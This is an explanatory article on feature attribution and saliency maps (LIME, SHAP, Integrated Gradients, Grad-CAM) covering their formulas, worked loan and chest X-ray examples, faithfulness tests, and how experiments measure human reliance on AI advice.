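# Feature attributions and saliency maps in human decision-making experiments

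## What attribution displays show and which decisions they are meant to help

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of a model's input, called a feature, raised or lowered the model's output in one case. A feature can be a pixel or region of an image, a column of a table, or a word. Scores laid over an image as colour or brightness form a saliency map, or heatmap. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the term "saliency map" for a map of the image areas that set one class of object apart from the others. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which date from 2016 or 2017, are among the most popular methods today.

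Engineers use attributions to look for faults in a model. Attributions are also shown to people who have to decide something with the AI's help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines that arrangement as one in which an AI makes a recommendation about a single case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person who can also see the case makes the final decision.

### Three displays

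Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network on images from a collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the network returns a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap of the areas most indicative of it, which the doctor sees as patches of colour on the grey image. In one published example, the network correctly located disease in the lower left and upper right lobes.

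The AI gives a probability, but the doctor has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia, usually with information the network never received. Neither CheXNet nor the four radiologists it was compared with could use the patient's history, though a history of fever and cough can help a doctor diagnose pneumonia from a nonspecific shadow. CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435, against the radiologists' average of 0.387. Missed cases and false alarms both lower F1, which is 1 when there are neither. The scores were measured against other radiologists' readings, and they are far enough from 1 that a doctor should expect to disagree with such a system fairly often.

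Heatmaps come in several styles. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* describes a survey that put the plain X-ray beside a Grad-CAM overlay, and beside a LIME version that greyed out everything except the regions that mattered to the prediction. Newer displays often add other information. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura et al. (2026) prepared a display for lay users with a photograph of a skin lesion, a melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a saliency map with an outline drawn by a human expert. These parts can be inconsistent. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 and the map overlapped the expert's outline by 90%, but the reliability score was 11.

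In a loan application, the data are a table row with entries such as income, years in the current job and missed payments. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20% and this applicant's at 34%. A bar chart shows that missed payments add 12 points, a short spell in the current job adds 6, and a good income subtracts 4. Charts like this usually come from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed so that the contributions add up exactly to the difference between a base value and the prediction. The model estimates the risk of default, but the loan officer must decide whether to lend, which also depends on what a default would cost and what a good customer would bring in.

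For text, the display colours words according to their scores. A website moderator might see a hotel review that a model has classed as fake and have to decide whether a real guest wrote it. Words that pushed the model towards "fake", such as "amazing" and "husband", appear in one colour, and words that pushed it the other way, such as "elevator", appear in another.

In all three cases the scores describe the model's output, not the world. The 12 points for missed payments mean that those payments raised the model's figure. The officer needs other information to judge whether they really make this applicant a worse risk.

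### Following advice and overriding it

People can misuse AI advice by following it when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting it when it is right, which is called underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on how to measure both. The field calls the goal appropriate reliance, meaning that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

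The overall share of right decisions is not a sufficient measure, as a hypothetical example shows. A loan officer handles 100 yes-or-no applications with an AI that is right on 80 of them. If the officer accepts every recommendation, 80 decisions are right and there is no underreliance, but the officer has followed all 20 errors and has not improved on the AI's accuracy. A colleague who overrides all 20 errors, along with ten correct recommendations, gets 90 right.

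Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude towards a system, while reliance is behaviour that an experimenter can observe case by case. People may rely on a system they distrust because their job requires it, or trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

### One prediction or the whole model

Each display above is a local explanation, meaning that it explains a single prediction. A global explanation summarises how the model behaves over all its cases. The two can differ a lot. For example, income may be the most important column across a bank's portfolio but count for little in the prediction for one applicant because missed payments dominate it.

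In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. To help people judge the model, they proposed showing a selection of explained cases, chosen to cover the features that matter most often. A doctor with a patient in the room needs the first kind of trust, while a hospital choosing which system to buy needs the second. Evidence that attributions help with one of these decisions does not show that they help with the other.

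### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned that researchers kept confusing the two. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their distinction and their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

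Suppose a pneumonia model has learned to respond to a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the film. A faithful heatmap would highlight that corner and look absurd, while a heatmap that highlighted a cloudy patch of lung would look plausible but be wrong about what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached it.

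*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation's plausibility does not depend on whether the model is right. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) notes that an explanation can be correct when the prediction is wrong, or the reverse, and that looking at the picture does not distinguish the two cases. So a doctor who finds a heatmap odd cannot tell from it alone whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

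### The hope, and what has to hold for it

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the case for explanations with a doctor and a patient with suspected flu. The model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They argue that people usually know something about their own field and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons behind it.

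Others had similar expectations. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues thought that once an AI was about as good as people, explanations would serve to establish "appropriate trust and confidence in users". Lundberg and Lee wrote that interpreting a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust". The US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) quotes its stated aim, which was for users to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. In DARPA's evaluation plan, as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes it, explanations lead to a better mental model of the system and better performance, and these lead to appropriate trust.

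The idea is easy to believe because some bad reasons are obvious. One of the classifiers in the LIME paper sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out messages right. Its explanations included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The word is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, and people can see this without training in machine learning.

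Most cases are harder, and the early evidence did not cover them. Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users to test whether explanations help with single predictions. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that users would recognise them. Their human participants did other tasks, such as choosing the better of two classifiers or removing bad words before retraining.

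For a display to improve a decision in the way the flu example suggests, all of these have to be true:

1. The scores reflect what the model computed.
2. The person reads the display correctly.
3. Good reasons look different from bad ones.
4. The person knows enough to judge which are which.
5. The person acts on that judgement.

Whether the scores reflect the model is a technical question that people cannot settle by looking at the displays. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites work from 2018 on some methods whose output stays the same when random weights replace the model's learned ones, so these methods cannot be explaining anything about the model.

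Attribution displays are hard to read correctly because they leave so much for the viewer to fill in. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, observes that a map shows where the relevant areas are but not how the AI uses the information in them. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people reason about an AI as they would about another person, by projecting their own beliefs onto it. A radiologist who sees colour over the lower lung will probably assume that the network responded to the same shadow a radiologist would. *Sensible AI* (2022) describes a radiologist in roughly this position, who looks for a plausible explanation that fits the map and, after finding one, has little inclination to search for the accurate one.

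Good and bad reasons may not always look different. They do in the "Posting" example, but pneumonia is often vague on an X-ray and overlaps with other conditions, as Rajpurkar and colleagues say. A network that mistook one of those conditions for pneumonia might well highlight the same patch it would highlight if it were right. Fok and Weld think the problem is general. In their view, attributions show something of how a model reached its answer but rarely let a person check that answer.

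A loan officer has to understand what each column means before judging whether it should count. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) draws two requirements from earlier studies. People need to understand how a feature relates to the outcome, and they need to understand how it is measured and what range of values it takes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) argue that an attribution gives information about how the model uses the features, but people must already know how the features should be used and can notice errors only by comparing the two.

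People do not automatically act on the judgement either. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they made predictions with an AI's help, and found three reasons for overriding it. Some participants had a strong view of the answer from the start, some saw something in the explanation that discredited the prediction, and some inferred from what they believed about the AI's limits that it was unreliable in that case. The early proponents had only the second in mind. Even then, a person may still not override the prediction because, as Fok and Weld remark, it is often more convenient to explain away a clash between the display and one's own intuition than to act on it.

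An attribution display could improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap for text that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this heatmap because the more sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the scores would have nothing to do with how the model works.

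Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, such as an attribution, because the software computes the explanation from those two things. Their ideal reasoner also knows how inputs and outcomes are related, which no doctor fully does. An explanation may therefore still benefit people, but only by helping them make better use of the input and prediction they already have.

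How much an explanation can improve decisions depends on the task. In an example with chest radiographs, Guo and colleagues scored a justified invasive procedure at 1, an unjustified one at 0 and doing nothing at 0.5. Using the patient's data perfectly, rather than ignoring it, raised the score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. That is the most any explanation could add in that task, but it doesn't show how close real doctors would come to it.

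Experiments on attribution displays give participants different tasks. In 54% of the studies that Müller reviewed, participants judged the AI, and in 40% they judged the image itself. The participants were mostly lay people, and experts in the subject of the images took part in only about one in eleven of the studies.

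## How attribution scores are computed and what they leave out

Some attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, treat the model as a black box, running it on altered versions of the input and recording how the output changes. Others, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, need access to the inside of a neural network and calculate how sensitive its output is to each part of the input. The resulting scores look alike on a screen but measure different things.

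### LIME

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the black-box model's behaviour near that input. It first divides the input into parts a person can recognise (words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image). It then makes many copies of the input, each with some words deleted or some patches greyed out, and runs the black-box model on every copy.

Copies close to the original count for more. The weight of a copy $z$ of the original $x$ is

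$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar. LIME then looks for the linear model $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black-box model's output for the copy, and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy kept. Each part's score is its coefficient, and LIME allows only a fixed number of coefficients to be nonzero to keep the explanation short.

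Suppose a model gives a hotel review a 0.80 probability of being fake. The probability is 0.50 without the word "amazing", 0.90 without "elevator", and 0.60 without either word. A linear model that starts at 0.60, adds 0.30 for "amazing" and subtracts 0.10 for "elevator" matches all four probabilities, so the words' scores are +0.30 and −0.10. If the probability without either word were 0.75 instead, no linear model could match all four, and the scores would depend on how much weight each version of the review had in the fit.

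Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain every model. They give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their overall sepia tint, which greying out patches will not reveal. A model may also be so non-linear, even close to the case being explained, that no linear fit is faithful. LIME can at least measure how well its linear model fits the copies, and they suggest showing that figure to the user.

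### Shapley values

SHAP takes its scores from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. In this case the players are the features and the proceeds are the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are available. With $n$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

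where $F$ is the full set of features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The last bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. So the score is the average effect of adding the feature, over every order in which one could add the features one by one.

In every order, the changes lead from the baseline, which is the output with no features available, to the prediction. That is why SHAP's scores add up to the difference:

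$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

Some attribution methods give scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and other papers call it completeness. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and meet two further conditions. A missing feature must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same.

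For example, a model might estimate the risk of default from two columns, income and debt. The average estimate is 0.30 and one applicant's is 0.45, so the attribution scores divide the difference of 0.15 between the two columns. With income alone the estimate is 0.20, and with debt alone it is 0.50.

If income is added first, the predicted risk falls from 0.30 to 0.20, a change of −0.10. If it is added after debt, the risk falls from 0.50 to 0.45, a change of −0.05, so income's average score is −0.075. Debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, for an average of +0.225. The two scores must add up to 0.15, the total change from 0.30 to 0.45. On a bar chart, the applicant's income appears to lower the risk a little and the debt appears to raise it a lot.

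The number of sets to evaluate doubles with each extra feature and exceeds a million with 20, so software usually estimates the scores. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the fit recover the Shapley values. Sets with nearly all or nearly none of the features get the most weight.

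### What counts as an absent feature

The model in the loan example needs both income and debt to run, so to compute a value "with income alone", the software has to fill in something for debt. It can do this in several reasonable ways, and the choice can change the sign of a score.

Suppose the bank has had 1,000 applicants and the model distinguishes only between high and low values. The applicant in the example has high income and high debt.

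| Income | Debt | Number of applicants | Risk according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 375 | 0.45 |
| High | Low | 125 | 0.05 |
| Low | Low | 500 | 0.25 |
| Low | High | 0 | 0.55 |

The marginal definition keeps this applicant's high income and draws the debt from all 1,000 applicants, whatever they earn. Of the 1,000, 37.5% have high debt, so the value with income alone is 0.375 × 0.45 + 0.625 × 0.05 = 0.20. Half have high income, so the value with debt alone is 0.50. The calculation above uses these figures.

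The conditional definition draws the debt only from applicants who also have high income. Three quarters of them have high debt, so the value with income alone rises to 0.35. Everyone with high debt has high income, so the value with debt alone is 0.45. Income now adds 0.05 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to a score of +0.025. Debt has a score of +0.125. The scores still add up to 0.15 and the prediction is still 0.45, but income now appears to raise the risk.

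Both scores are valid. For any given level of debt, this model predicts a lower risk for people with high income, and the marginal score reflects that. The conditional score also accounts for the relationship between income and debt. High earners at this bank usually owe a lot, so learning that an applicant earns a lot slightly raises their predicted risk.

Another option is to fill in missing values from a single reference applicant, called a fixed baseline. The scores then depend on which applicant is chosen.

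| Source of the missing values | Baseline | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (marginal) | 0.30 | −0.075 | +0.225 |
| Applicants with the same known value (conditional) | 0.30 | +0.025 | +0.125 |
| A reference applicant with low income and low debt | 0.25 | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| A reference applicant with high income and low debt | 0.05 | 0 | +0.40 |

Each definition has a drawback. The marginal calculation uses the model's figure of 0.55 for people with low income and high debt, but the bank has never had such an applicant, so the figure is a guess. The conditional calculation avoids impossible combinations, but it is hard to estimate when there are many columns. It can also give a score to a column the model ignores if that column is informative about one the model uses. A fixed baseline is quick to compute, but someone has to justify the choice of baseline.

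Readers can't tell what the bars in a chart mean from the label "SHAP" alone. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the marginal and conditional definitions agree only when the features are independent, which is rarely true of columns in financial or medical records. In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined a feature's absence conditionally, but then assumed that the features were independent to make the calculation practical, which gives the marginal version. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values and also tried them out with fraud analysts.

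Closely related columns also make rankings unreliable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved with computer-checked theorems that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, as monthly and annual income are. Either of two such columns is equally likely to rank higher. To address this, they propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models.

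### Gradients

For neural networks there is a more direct approach. An image network computes a score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and the gradient of that score with respect to the image,

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

is the amount by which a tiny change in each pixel would raise or lower it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* was an early source of saliency maps of this kind.

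Plain gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Imagine a network with a single input whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient there is zero and the input gets no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this with Integrated Gradients. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, changes it gradually into the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

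$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole difference in output. Integrated Gradients always obeys the same sum rule as Shapley values. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are usually enough to get within 5% of the right total.

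Two methods can both obey the sum rule and still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because the output equals that input all along the path. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

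With a black baseline, a black pixel can never get a score, because its value is the same in the image and the baseline, which makes the first factor in the formula zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe this side effect in *SmoothGrad* for methods that multiply gradients by pixel values. Even if a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball.

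Their own method deals with a different problem, which is that gradient maps look speckled. They found that the gradient for a pixel can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

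Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. They had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye. They looked mainly at whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which tests a map's plausibility but not its faithfulness to the model.

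The way software turns scores into colours also affects what people see. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps them, the map may look almost entirely black. The software can show positive and negative scores in different colours or show only their size. Smilkov and colleagues found that showing only size gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, but viewers then can't tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

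### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the network's internal picture of the image rather than with individual pixels. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter in the last of these layers produces a small grid, called a feature map, that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the class $c$, by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

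$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets every negative total to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Grad-CAM's last step removes regions that counted against the class, so a doctor looking at a map for pneumonia cannot see which areas lowered the network's score for it. The map's values also do not add up to the prediction, so the doctor can tell little from the strength of the colour about how much a region contributed in absolute terms.

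Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Software stretches the grid over the image and blends the colours, which gives the highlighted area a smoother outline than so few values can support.

Selvaraju and colleagues admit that although Grad-CAM easily locates the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map does not make clear why the network chose the label "tiger cat" in particular. They multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a sharper method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

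### Questions that scores do not answer

None of these formulas includes the real outcome, so debt gets a score of +0.225 in the loan example whether the applicant later defaults or repays.

Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, repeats the point that a heatmap of a medical image shows where the model responded but not what it responded to, which could be the tissue's density, its texture or the edge of a rib. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly say that their own method does not address how features interact or what logic the network applies to them.

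Scores are also a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed. Under the conditional definition, high income has a score of +0.025, so a loan officer could easily conclude that the applicant would look safer with a lower income. In fact, a lower income would raise the model's predicted risk to 0.55. The marginal scores have the right signs but misstate the size of the change. High debt has a marginal score of 0.225, but switching to low debt would cut the predicted risk by 0.40.

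An attribution that correctly describes the model may still be wrong about what causes the outcome. If people with irregular work tend both to borrow heavily and to default, debt will predict default even if it doesn't cause it. An applicant whose parents paid off the debt would get a better score from the model but might be just as likely to default. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that these associations have a causal meaning only under assumptions researchers rarely state.

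### Sanity checks

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Data scientists encounter these disagreements in their work and have no correct answer to check them against. One test is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the model's output falls, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output could fall only because the altered image is unlike anything the network saw in training.

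In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods without knowing the correct map. They assumed only that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. In one test, they replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

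Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. The sharp detail that Guided Grad-CAM adds is therefore weak evidence about what the network has learned.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores lost any relation to the original signs almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the shape of a bird was still visible in the map long afterwards. Adebayo and colleagues put this down to the multiplication by the input, which carries the outlines of the photograph into the map. They also showed that an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Someone who finds a map convincing because it traces the object may therefore be responding to the photograph rather than to information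 about the model.

The tests can rule a method out but cannot show that it is faithful, because a map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong region.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes some of the failures, reporting that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test depends on the data and the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to recognise each. A good map should highlight only the object that determines the label. Guided Backpropagation's maps did this and were visibly different from those of a random network, so the method passed the modified test, as did plain gradients. Its original failure may therefore partly reflect the choice of images, although success with artificial pairs of objects is weak evidence that it works on X-rays.

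### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a person who uses certain attribution scores to infer how a model behaves may do no better than random guessing. The proof applies to methods that are complete, meaning that they obey the sum rule, and linear, meaning that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The proof also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

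Suppose two models predict default from income alone, and both give an average risk of 0.30 and a risk of 0.45 for this applicant. The sum rule forces the score for income to be +0.15 in both. Yet earning slightly more might lower the applicant's risk in one model and raise it in the other. The score doesn't show this difference because it depends only on the applicant's prediction and the average.

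The result applies to questions that people commonly use attributions to answer, such as what an applicant should change to get a better decision or whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

The theorem shows that the inference can fail, but this result depends on an assumption about the class of models, so SHAP can still be useful for some models. If a model is linear and its columns are independent, the SHAP score for income is the model's coefficient multiplied by the gap between the applicant's income and the average. A loan officer who knows that both conditions hold can work out whether a higher income raises or lowers the model's output. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM because their scores do not obey the sum rule, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

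Sarpong and Commey respond to results like these with a ten-item reporting checklist. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study that shows people a heatmap or a ranking should state the assumptions behind it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to ask, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. The loan officer can find out what the model would predict with low debt by entering low debt and running it again, which gives 0.05 in the example.

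## How experiments test whether a display helps

Researchers test whether a heatmap or bar chart helps people by giving them similar cases with and without the display and comparing the results. In a decision task, participants answer the real question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. In a model-focused task, they judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer or reporting a fault in it.

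### Three baselines

Suppose radiologists working alone are right on 65 of 100 X-rays. When they also see an AI's answer and a heatmap, they are right on 70. The AI's answer alone could account for the improvement, so the experiment also needs an advice-only condition, in which radiologists see the same answer without the heatmap. If they still get 70 right, the heatmap made no difference to accuracy.

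A 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Müller, found that people performed better with explained AI advice than without AI, but no better than with unexplained AI advice. Müller excluded several studies of how well people find a target in an image because their designs did not separate the benefit of the saliency map from the benefit of the AI.

The AI's score on its own is a third baseline. If the AI alone is right on 80 of the X-rays, the radiologists would do better to accept everything it recommends. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In the studies Müller reviewed, people with saliency maps usually did no better than the AI alone. In the few studies where they did better, people with no map, or with a deliberately uninformative one, often did better than the AI too.

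An advice-only condition has to match the heatmap condition in everything except the explanation. If only the heatmap group sees how confident the AI is, the comparison measures the combined effect of the heatmap and the confidence information. Some researchers also add a placebo, such as random highlights or a map of visually striking areas computed without the network. Comparing the heatmap with a placebo shows whether people benefit from what the heatmap contains or just from having something extra to look at.

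### A hundred cases

Total accuracy can hide what a display does, just as it hid the loan officer's overreliance in the earlier example. Suppose again that the AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If people follow a share $a$ of the right advice and a share $b$ of the wrong advice, their score is

$$80a + 20(1-b)$$

The table compares an advice-only group with groups that see two imaginary heatmaps.

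| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 | 70 |
| Heatmap A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 86 | 70 |
| Heatmap B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 | 76 |

With Heatmap A, people accept eight more correct recommendations and eight more wrong ones, so their score does not change. A researcher who reported only total accuracy would conclude that the heatmap had no effect, even though it nearly doubled overreliance.

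People score higher with heatmap B because they follow the AI more often, and the AI is usually right. The gap between the two rates is 25 percentage points, the same as with advice only, so by that measure people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A notice saying that the AI is right 80% of the time might have raised scores as much. If the AI were right in only half the cases, the same rates would give an average score of 62.5 both with advice only and with heatmap B. Whether heatmap B seems to help therefore depends on how many wrong recommendations the researchers put in the test.

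A display that helped people recognise the AI's errors would widen the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If they followed 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, they would score 86, which is better than the AI alone.

Researchers should report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, not just overall accuracy or how often people agree with the AI. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

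### First answers and switching

In some experiments, participants see the case and the advice together. In others, they answer first, then see the advice and can change their answer. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer, four showed the advice with the case, and some did both.

It matters what a person answers before the AI helps, because someone who agrees with the AI may have been persuaded by it or may already have thought the same. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier work for inferring reliance from a single answer given with the AI's help.

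The advice-only group in the table shows how misleading that can be. Suppose these people first answer alone and get 65 cases right. They disagree with the AI on 45 cases, and the AI is right on 30 of these while they are right on the other 15. After seeing the advice, they switch on 10 of the 30 and 5 of the 15, and they keep every answer that matches the AI's. Their score becomes 65 + 10 − 5 = 70.

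In their final answers, participants followed 75% of the AI's right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, but this gap came entirely from what they already knew about the cases. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer a third of the time whether it was right or wrong, so the gap doesn't show that they could spot bad advice.

Researchers summarise this behaviour with several measures:

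- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer, here 15 of 45, or 33%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in much the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the human and AI recommendations differ.
- Relative AI reliance counts only the disagreements in which the AI was right. It is the share in which people switched, here 10 of 30, or 33%.
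- Relative self-reliance counts only the disagreements in which the person was right. It is the share in which people kept their answer, here 10 of 15, or 67%.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for all three. Someone who always recognised the better answer would score 100% on both of the last two. These two add up to 100% when people are equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong, as in this example.

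Different measures can lead to different conclusions. If the people who saw heatmap B had started from the same first answers, their relative AI reliance would be 60% and their relative self-reliance 53%. The sum, 113%, suggests slightly better judgement than in the advice-only group, even though the gap between the rates in the table did not change.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure, called the weight of advice, which is usually calculated as

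$$\frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A loan officer who first puts the risk of default at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Like the switch fraction, this weight measures how much people rely on the AI but not whether they should.

Asking people for a first answer makes them think about the case before they see the AI's advice, which they might not do at work. They may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, so results from this design may not carry over to software that shows the AI's answer from the start.

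Researchers also record how long people take to decide and how confident they are. A display that let people decide equally well in less time would be useful, but Müller cites several studies in which saliency maps slowed people down. Greater confidence is a benefit only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

### Who sees what, and whose advice

In a between-participants design, each person works under one condition. Chance differences in skill between the groups can then look like an effect of the display, so the groups have to be large. In a within-participants design, each person works under every condition and serves as their own comparison, which takes fewer people. However, someone who has learned from heatmaps that the AI relies on backgrounds will still remember this when working without them. Varying the order of the conditions can balance such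 effects but cannot remove them. Nearly half of the studies in Müller's review combined the two designs.

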